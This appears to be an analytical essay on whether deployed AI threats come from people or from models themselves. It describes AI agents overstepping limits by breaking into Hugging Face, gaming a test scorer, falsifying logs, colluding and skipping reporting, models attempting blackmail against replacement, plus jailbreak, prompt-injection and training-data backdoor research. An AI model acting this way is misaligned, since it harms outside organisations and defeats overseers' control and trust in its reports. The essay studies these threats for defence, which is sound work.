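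A second test, like a second monitor, helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness. If the second test independently caught 80 per cent of the 20 bad models left in the first case, 4 would remain among 904 models, or 0.4 per cent. But models that had recognised the first test would probably recognise a similar one.

Retraining can also undo part of the benefit. Suppose the developer retrains the 80 rejected models until they pass, and a quarter of them learn to recognise the test instead of improving. Of the 1,000 models that now pass, 40 are bad. That is 4 per cent, nearly twice the share if she had discarded the failures. This can happen without any model planning to evade the test, because her procedure keeps whatever passes.

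### Pope's reply, and a signal that is wrong

Pope responded to worries about reward hacking by arguing that large pretrained models generalise well from limited signals. The evidence partly supports him. Some recent models rarely hack, and fixing the training environment removes much of the problem. Jose and Stastny's experiment suggests that a model responds to both the reward and what an action means in its context.

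But a limited training signal is different from a wrong one. The signal was limited in the RoBERTa study that Pope cited, because the rule and the shortcut fit the examples equally well. It is wrong in a programming task with faulty tests, where a program that exploits the tests earns the reward and one that does what was asked doesn't. Every round of training then works against any good tendencies the model got from pretraining.

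A model that generalises well can also generalise from a bad lesson. If it is rewarded for cheating on one kind of test, it can draw a broader conclusion about how to behave, which is more worrying than learning only to cheat on that kind of test. The later evidence supports Pope's advice not to reward an AI for bad actions, but it also shows that the advice is hard to follow, because the developer has to find the loopholes before the model does. Developers should therefore have someone attack the scoring system before a long run of reinforcement learning, even if they are sure the model is not trying to cause harm.

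## Do models act against their operators when nobody has attacked them?

Pope's observation that models don't attack their own rules was based on chatbots. To test it on agents, researchers need cases in which an agent with tools and a task broke its operator's limits without anyone tricking it. Anthropic staged such cases in 2025. In 2026, AI companies began to find cases in their own records that nobody had staged.

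### Staged tests

Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that Anthropic then tested 16 models and found that the problem was not limited to its own. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes the tests as simulations of company life in which leading models, under enough pressure, took harmful actions to reach their goals or keep themselves running.

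Critics call such scenarios contrived. The emails gave the model both a reason to act and a secret to use, and few real inboxes contain that combination. Suppose a model attempts blackmail in half the staged runs, but a comparable situation comes up only once in ten million real tasks. An operator should then expect one blackmail attempt in 20 million tasks. The staged test measures how often the model attempts blackmail in that situation, but not how often the situation occurs. A model might also take the emails for fiction and write the threat that seems to fit the plot.

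In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, make a broader criticism. They compare research on scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to test whether apes could master language. They think the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory. An ape that signs "banana" may be asking for one, or may just have learned that the gesture brings fruit. Similarly, a model that writes a threat may be trying to avoid replacement, or may be continuing a story in a familiar way.

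Anthropic's tests show that training had not ruled out blackmail in the models it tested. To learn what caused the blackmail, researchers would have to vary the scenario, for instance by removing the threat of replacement to see whether the blackmail stopped.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted in ways nobody had scripted, with no malicious user involved. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions allowed the agent to use only that flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another.

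METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' conduct. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

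The trouble began in May. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note in a shared internal system asking other agents for it. Other agents found notes like this and began writing their own. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. After a security alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test that had caused it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

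In early July the agents' traffic brought the shared system down. OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and rebuilt the system, which erased the messages. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet.

One agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages between them. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the message board. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and passed unfinished projects to agents with more time left. One agent assigned jobs to hundreds of others.

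On 11 July the agents began a large-scale attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. They ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and copied private data and source code. Early on 12 July, many of the agents abruptly stopped, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had gained administrator control of one of its research clusters.

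Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Delangue was absolving the company of planning an attack, but his statement doesn't explain what its agents were trying to do.

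### Did the agents know they had gone too far?

Fortune (2026) said in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. He thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and described it as somewhat cautious while it mapped out what it could do.

The transcripts contradict Fortune's claim about what the agents knew. In the samples METR checked, agents often wrote that they or other agents were doing things the task didn't allow, and METR found none that took the attack for an intended part of the test. One noted that its user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another acknowledged the attack was out of scope and reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

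Some of the agents' behavior supports Carreira's impression of caution. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another could have deleted or restarted some of Hugging Face's machines but refrained because of the ethical risk, though it kept using access it shouldn't have had. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents for permission. One of them refused, saying the email would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third agent seems to have dropped the idea.

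Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. METR searched all its transcripts and found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did so. One reasoned that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task, and others saw no easy way to report anything but didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns with the other agents on the message board instead.

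### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI calls the agents' actions an unintended "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. It says they were cheating by looking for solutions online. METR found that most were instead trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the required flaw. Because of something they had read about ExploitGym, they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Many spent the following days looking for a way to make a forged success look genuine. They hoped records on Hugging Face would show how the scorer made its decision.

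METR used AI to classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Useful access or passwords in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
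| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent were mainly motivated by the scorer, and about 30 per cent were mainly looking for solutions or records. METR had no time to check these classifications closely and often found the two motives hard to separate.

The distinction still matters for the dispute about adversaries. Stealing an answer sheet helps a student cheat on one exam, but learning how the examiners detect cheating targets their supervision and can help the student cheat on every exam they set.

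The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how they had obtained the flag, so they could have passed with a forged one, and the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. Because they believed they would fail if the scorer caught them, they studied it and spent days adapting to a defence that didn't exist. That should worry anyone who expects a warning about checks to discourage cheating.

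Some agents seem to have lost sight of their own tasks. Several ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but might help other agents, sometimes after another agent had pressed them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists this tendency to adopt goals from one another as one of four causes of the incident, along with reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and unauthorised communication. In one example, an agent paused because it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

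An agent that attacks because of another agent's message is in some ways like the victim of a prompt injection. But no attacker wrote these messages, so an operator watching only for malicious people would have missed the source of the instructions.

### Falsified records

Some agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. At least a fifth showed a clear interest in doing so, and METR found clear evidence of false entries in 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. These were all small, obvious trials. METR saw no sign that agents had managed to rewrite earlier entries, but said it might have missed more skilful tampering. The 7 per cent is therefore probably an underestimate.

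OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But METR found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use records other than those transcripts, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

Almost all the agents' stated reasoning about tampering concerned the scorer, and they also often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people, such as harmless-sounding descriptions on malicious files. This makes a plot against OpenAI's staff less likely. But an agent that tampers with automatic checks still deceives the operator who relies on them, even if it thinks only about the checks.

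METR's method makes its findings somewhat less certain. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One failed to make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive. METR caught no deliberate lies by the reviewing agents but wasn't confident it would have noticed them.

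The warning from Summerfield and colleagues about human traits applies here too. The agents wrote about sacrifice, fairness and their peers, but models trained on human writing might use such words whatever was going on inside them. The evidence about their conduct is firmer. They exchanged the messages, and 700 of them joined the attack, whether or not they felt any loyalty to one another.

### How much the setting explains

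OpenAI regards the incident as an outlier, and the conditions were unusual. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents were working on hacking tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. Agents were also more likely to join the message board if OpenAI had given them more time to reason.

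The hacking task explains less than it might seem to, because the agents that started leaving notes in May were not taking a hacking test. One was completing a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't open, and another needed a missing scientific database. Broken links and missing files are common in ordinary workplaces, so agents can receive impossible tasks outside the laboratory too.

The other 5 per cent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with safeguards that were missing from the test. We can't tell from this percentage whether GPT-5.6 Sol or the unreleased model was more inclined to attack, because it also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched and how long they ran.

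After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI's customers use. A separate model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the attack.

These results suggest that customers face much less danger than the incident alone would imply. But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a widely used product. If an agent attacked outside systems in 1 per cent of difficult tasks without the safeguards, it would still make 100 attacks in a million such tasks with them. The models might also have recognised the new test, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

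The share of agents that misbehaved depends heavily on which agents are counted. If "tens of thousands" meant only 20,000, the 1,200 agents that used the message board were 6 per cent of the total, and the 700 attackers were 3.5 per cent. But more than 90 per cent of the agents already on the board when the attack began took part in it.

### Hostile goals, overreach or error

The agents wasted effort because they misjudged the scorer, and because some wrongly hoped that Hugging Face's systems might control the programs they were attacking. But error doesn't explain the break-in, because many agents knew they had no permission. Unlike Hardy's compiler, which couldn't tell that it was using the wrong authority, these agents often noticed the problem and carried on.

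Most of the evidence suggests that the agents overstepped to get their tasks done. The misconduct occurred mostly on tasks with no honest solution. It also became much rarer when OpenAI restored the usual instructions, which would be surprising if the models had a fixed goal of doing harm. One coordinating agent seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face once the attack turned up nothing useful for its task.

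The case for hostile goals is weaker. The best evidence that the agents had an aim beyond the task is that they were willing to sacrifice their own results for the group, but the group was also trying to pass the test. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together in other settings, so the habit of helping other agents may have carried over. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, so its findings can't rule out hostile goals.

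Overreach is therefore the best explanation, but it doesn't support the view that only malicious users are adversaries. These agents searched for weaknesses and adapted to defences, as an adversary would. Models cheated far less once Thaman removed their shortcuts, but OpenAI's agents found a new route within about two days of a repair. The results differed partly because many of OpenAI's agents had no honest way to succeed. The internal model had also trained while the earlier message board was in use, and according to OpenAI, training had rewarded similar behaviour.

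In the incident, agents broke into a real company without anyone asking them to, so warnings about overreach now meet lc's demand for a proof of concept. Warnings that a model is secretly pursuing hostile goals still don't meet it.

### Other cases found in testing

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of test environments that summer and reached the systems of real organisations. The article also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8 per cent. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that setup could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 14 per cent.

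That figure is useful because it counts the runs in which nothing went wrong, while most other reports describe only failures. According to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, it emerged in September that an OpenAI agent doing research had hacked an Australian national healthcare database. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to police in Philadelphia, submitted a federal form against instructions, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*).

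OpenAI's public list of incidents had grown to 19 by October. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report based on one in Fortune, describes four that OpenAI had just added, all from June. In one, a model found someone's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task. The model had questioned whether this was allowed, but reasoned that the wallet's details were public, the money was probably abandoned and someone else might steal it anyway.

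In another of the four cases, OpenAI had forbidden an agent to use the internet. The agent found a way round the ban and kept developing it after finding another way to answer, and even after finishing the task. This is harder to explain as overreach, because the workaround no longer helped with the task. It might be a habit that training had rewarded, or a sign that the agent had come to value access for its own sake. We can't tell which from a single case. Researchers could repeat the task many times and see how often agents keep looking for access they no longer need.

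On 6 October, a model assigned to check results tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. Operators often use one model to supervise another because people can't read everything, and this case shows that the supervising model may also need checking.

Organisations often don't notice when a model accesses their systems. On 15 October, India's computer emergency agency, Cert-In, warned that AI models had accessed live Indian systems during research and evaluations and had opened personal and confidential records. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports that none of the affected organisations had detected the access. They learned of it because the AI companies reviewed their own records and reported what they found. The number of known cases therefore depends partly on how thoroughly AI companies check their records.

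### What happens in ordinary use

Tests are a poor guide to how often models act against their operators when customers use them. Testers choose difficult tasks, sometimes remove safeguards, and may let an agent work for days, whereas customers mostly give agents easier jobs and keep the safeguards on. But customers also give agents real passwords, and few check the results as closely as testers would.

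Reports from ordinary use often mix several kinds of event. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that US banks have found unapproved agents in customers' accounts, some acting independently of their instructions. Typically the customer had given the agent a login, which most banks' rules forbid. If the agent follows the customer's wishes, it isn't acting against its operator, even though the bank hasn't authorised it. One senior bank official said banks struggle to distinguish such an agent from one that has gone rogue.

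Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The cases show that this can happen in business use, although Cyera sells security products and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Damage can come from a simple mistake, such as deleting the wrong database, so it doesn't always mean that an agent acted against its operator. Whether 188 cases is many or few also depends on how many tasks agents performed.

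A survey by another security company, Salt Security, has a similar weakness. Nearly half of the security and technology professionals who responded had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an AI agent in the past year, as Cross reports. This figure counts respondents who reported at least one incident, so it doesn't show how often agents misbehave. If a company's agents performed 10,000 tasks a year, and each task had a 1 in 14,000 chance of going wrong, the company would have about a 51 per cent chance of at least one incident. With a million tasks, a failure rate 100 times lower would give the same chance. Some of the respondents' suspicions may also be mistaken.

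Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report from 23 November, says that all major US banks use AI agents and that no bank had so far suffered an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Several had restricted their own agents in response to that incident. The banks' record is mildly reassuring, since they have good reason to watch their systems closely. But the Indian organisations did not notice the agents in their systems, so an incident at a bank could also have gone unnoticed.

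None of these reports provides a rate of deliberate overreach in ordinary use. Estimating one would require a large random sample of customers' tasks, including the uneventful ones, and a way to separate mistakes from knowing violations. If reviewers examined 3 million tasks and found no violation, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in a million, provided they would have recognised a violation. Violations are hard to recognise, however. OpenAI had the complete records of its own tests but didn't discover three of the four June incidents until August or September.

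## How much of the threat comes from people?

When Pope wrote about attacks on chatbots in 2023, he was thinking of the user, but other people can attack agents too. A user may still try to make a model break its rules. A stranger may also attack the user through an email or web page that the model reads, and a criminal may use a working model as a tool against people who have no connection to it. Researchers can study jailbreaks and prompt injections by staging them in competitions, but for evidence of misuse they depend mostly on what AI companies find in their own records.

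### Users who attack the model's rules

Developers often test a defence by trying a fixed list of known attacks on it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) thought this made defences look far better than they were, so in *The Attacker Moves Second* they tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. According to the original papers, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences. In some of the new attacks, a program proposed a prompt, scored the result and used the score to propose a better one. Others came from a competition with more than 500 participants. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

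Two of the defences were meant mainly to stop jailbreaks. One adds carefully chosen wording to the model's instructions, and automatic attacks got past it in 96 to 98 per cent of tests. The other, Circuit Breakers, trains the model on examples of attacks, and attacks against it had a 100 per cent success rate. MetaSecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, also relies on training. It let through 2 per cent of the attacks in a fixed test, but 96 per cent once the attacker adapted.

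This is close to a direct test of Pope's imaginary filter. MetaSecAlign's block rate fell from 98 per cent to 4 per cent when only the attacker changed. Pope was right that attackers adapt and that a high block rate can fall sharply when they do.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and sometimes let them see a detector's confidence scores, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. Their figures therefore don't show how quickly an ordinary user would get past a defence. They still think detectors are useful against unskilled attackers. Skill matters, since on a selection of the tests the automatic search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded every time.

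### Strangers who write what the model reads

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate their policies. Direct attacks, in which the competitor played the user, succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time, while indirect attacks, which reached the model through material from a third party, succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, with success rates of 4.2 per cent for direct attacks and 36.8 per cent for indirect ones.

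These rates can't be shares of all attempts, because the competitors' 1.8 million attempts produced about 62,000 violations, or 3.4 per cent. They are more useful for comparing the two routes than for estimating how likely a single attempt is to work. The gap may exist because developers have spent years training models to refuse users' bad requests, and less time training them to treat web pages as untrusted.

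*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition devoted to indirect attacks. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. For example, an agent sorting someone's email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models weren't reliably more resistant.

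Even the lowest success rate gives limited protection, because an attacker who can email a million people's agents doesn't need a high one. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success after 139 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, and after 8 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each model's total of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the success rate stayed about the same throughout the competition. This seems to count against Pope, because the rate should have risen if attackers learn. But Dziemian and colleagues had removed exact repeats of an attack on the same model and scenario, so the rate doesn't reflect the simplest way to exploit a discovery, which is to reuse it. Competitors could also move on to new scenarios. Some of what they learned did carry over, because certain general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios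 and on several families of models. The steady rate also means that competitors weren't running out of new attacks.

Real attackers would usually find the task harder than the competitors did, because the competitors could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, and don't offer them as an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

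*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why developers may never fix prompt injection completely. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types text into a web form and the site's database runs part of it as a command. Programmers learned to send the command and the data separately so the database can't confuse them. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare. A language model reads both as a single stream, so developers can't separate them in the same way. Borrowing Hardy's idea, David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He expects a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection if developers build models into most applications without allowing for this.

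If he is right, the threat model for every agent that reads outside material should include hostile strangers, however good the model's values are. That supports Pope's claim that people are the adversaries of deployed systems, but in these attacks the user is the victim.

### People who use a model against others

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of misuse. In September 2025 the company detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes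 reviewing and approving the plan.

People chose the targets and made the main decisions, such as what data to take. They also deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, so the campaign combined misuse with something like a jailbreak. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a group that the company links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. The group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrite it until it escaped detection.

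Pope's adaptive attacker was a person who thought of another method when one was blocked. In this operation, people chose all the aims and set up the process, but AI agents detected the defence and worked around it. Much of the intelligence that made the group an adversary in the security sense came from the model.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5 per cent, had used it to move through a network after breaking in, but these tended to be the most dangerous. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second.

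That rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the change. Their score adds together the threat an account poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score highly without having harmed anyone.

### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

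Nicholas Carlini, who worked on the study of the 12 defences, is a security specialist. In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he described how his field had spent a decade on one small problem. Changes to a picture that were too small for a person to see could make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole. Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on the subject, but the best defences improved until about 2020 and only a little after that.

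Many of the published defences didn't work at all. Carlini showed this with one from a leading security conference, whose classifier correctly labelled 92 per cent of ordinary pictures. Its designers had tested it with an attack that made it more accurate. Carlini reversed the attack by changing one character in the test, and the accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

He expected alignment researchers to have a harder time, because a picture has a correct label but nobody can write a formula for whether an answer helps someone build a bomb. He granted that text might be easier to defend than pictures, because an attacker has fewer possible changes to make. He worried more that nobody would know whether a defence had succeeded. He could check a defence for a picture classifier in two days, but he thought no one knew how to do the same for a language model. The 12 defences support his concern, since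 most of their designers had believed they worked.

Carlini also gave a reason to study attacks even if no attacker is expected. He argued that if a person who is trying to make a model deceive its user can't do it, the model won't deceive its user by chance. This is a sound way to gain confidence in a model, provided the person has searched hard enough. But a determined attacker can also find failures that would almost never occur by accident, as MIRI's calculation about random inputs showed, so the high success rates of adaptive attacks are weak evidence of how models behave when nobody is attacking them.

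His main advice was to choose an alignment problem that doesn't also require solving his field's problem. Pope could agree with that, since he doesn't expect a model to resist every corrupting input.

However, the problem may come back through how developers train a model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that most alignment proposals rely on a second, "helper" model to train or check the main one. A main model with good values might do little harm even if people could fool it, but a helper that can be fooled is more serious because training may teach the main model to exploit the helper's mistakes, as happens with flawed reward models.

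Skill at a task does not guarantee resistance to attack either. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program to play against KataGo, which is better than any human at the board game Go. Their program beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games, although training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Carlini's experience is therefore relevant to training as well as to hostile users, at least where one model's judgements are used to train another.

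### Who does the thinking in an injected agent?

Suppose a stranger's email tells a company's agent to send him its customer list. The stranger doesn't know where the list is, what the file is called or which tools the agent has, so he supplies only the goal and the agent plans how to carry it out. The agent then writes its employer a summary of the morning's email that doesn't mention the list.

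"The only intelligence is the user" is wrong about this case, because the malicious person isn't the user and isn't the only intelligence involved. Pope's own wording holds up better, because the model wasn't looking for flaws until a person gave it a reason to. But the amount of damage now depends on the agent's ability as much as the attacker's, so an unskilled attacker who takes control of a very capable agent can do far more damage than he could alone.

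Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that defenders shouldn't spend much effort deciding which part of such an attack belongs to AI. They argue that specialists in attacking AI models and specialists in attacking ordinary software should work as one team, since a real attacker will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit. They make a partial exception for misaligned models, where the software itself is the adversary. They say this differs substantially from existing threat models in cybersecurity, although they see a parallel with insider threats.

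### Backdoors that outsiders plant

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model. It appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, so an outsider can try to plant a backdoor by publishing suitable documents and waiting for developers to collect them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing poisoned documents into the training text. 100 documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. People had assumed that an attacker would need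 to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make larger models harder to poison. The backdoor in this experiment was fairly harmless, however, as it only made the model produce gibberish.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous backdoor. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text used to train three small models, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to run a command that would give the attacker control of the user's computer. They gave each agent 32 tries at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent produced the command at least once.

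| Size of model (parameters) | Success with a trigger that occurs naturally in the victim's work | Success with a rare trigger that the attacker has to insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models also did as well as a clean one on standard tests, with average scores of 58.5 and 58.3 per cent. A developer could not have detected the poisoning from those tests.

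These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone has done this to a commercial product. But the effect grew steadily with model size, which is a reason for concern about larger models. An attacker might also be able to supply enough poisoned text. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training text took about 100 million tokens (fragments of words), but the largest model still showed some effect with about 500,000.

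A model with a backdoor is an insider threat created by an outsider. It uses access that its operator gave it, even if none of the operator's users are malicious. The attacker may have published the poisoned documents years earlier and never touched the model. This contradicts Pope's view that human attackers come in after training, in conversations with the finished model. A person who poisons training text is looking for flaws in the developer's methods. Pope is right that gradient descent is indifferent, but a human adversary can still use it.

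In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the model had learned one fixed response and a person would decide what happened next, so it doesn't follow that the model had become an independent adversary. A backdoor also limits Carlini's argument from failed attacks, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may search for weeks without finding a backdoor that the person who planted it can set off immediately.

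### Comparing the recorded harm

People have used AI models to do serious, deliberate damage. Anthropic describes criminals who stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to force the company to pay. Another group broke into a software provider and stole data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

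The worst recorded case of models acting unprompted is the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents copied private data and source code. Judged by recorded harm, then, the main threat from deployed models still comes from people, as Pope would expect.

But the two records come from different kinds of search. Anthropic employs a team to look for misuse, and says that the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse" because it picks the most notable ones. Those cases make misuse look more dramatic than it usually is. But the company sees only what people do with its own models, so it misses criminals who run freely available models on their own computers. AI also didn't cause all the harm in these cases. Thieves stole customer databases and demanded ransoms long before Claude existed, so a fair measure of its contribution is how much less they would have stolen without it.

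Most known cases of models acting unprompted come from tests, where misconduct is probably more common and easier to find than in ordinary use. A company may also be more willing to publicise a criminal it has caught than a fault in its own product. The records of human misuse and model misconduct don't include how many tasks went well, so nobody can calculate comparable rates from them.

The comparison is also changing quickly. In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues wrote that misaligned systems appeared to pose very little risk, or showed misalignment only in artificial scenarios. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but the attack on Hugging Face came ten months later.

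Some incidents may be recorded under the wrong cause. In Dziemian and colleagues' study, competitors' attacks succeeded only if the agent's reply showed no sign of them. A company attacked this way might find that its agent had deleted a file for no apparent reason, and report that the model had acted on its own. To rule out a human attacker, investigators would have to check everything the agent had read before it acted and, in case of a backdoor, the text developers used to train it.

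## What changes in a defence when the model is listed as a threat

An operator has to choose defences before knowing whether an incident will begin with a person or with the model. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to fix faults in its online shop's software. The agent can change the code repository, install ready-made components from an internal package source that gets them from the public internet, and use a deployment key to release new versions of the shop to customers. The company wants to protect its customers' data, keep the shop running and keep out any code it hasn't approved.

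The threats the company should guard against depend on what it assumes about the agent. The agent may simply make mistakes. An outsider may steer it through text it reads, such as a customer's bug report. Or it may exceed its limits to finish a task, with nobody steering it.

| | The agent errs | An outsider steers it | It exceeds its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Deletes a payment check that looks redundant | Adds a secret way in, as a bug report told it to | Rewrites a failing test so that its fix seems to work |
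| Package source | Installs the wrong component because the names are similar | Installs a component that the attacker published | Exploits a flaw in the store to fetch a missing file from the internet |
| Deployment key | Releases an unfinished version | Releases the attacker's code | Releases an unapproved fix because the reviewer is away |

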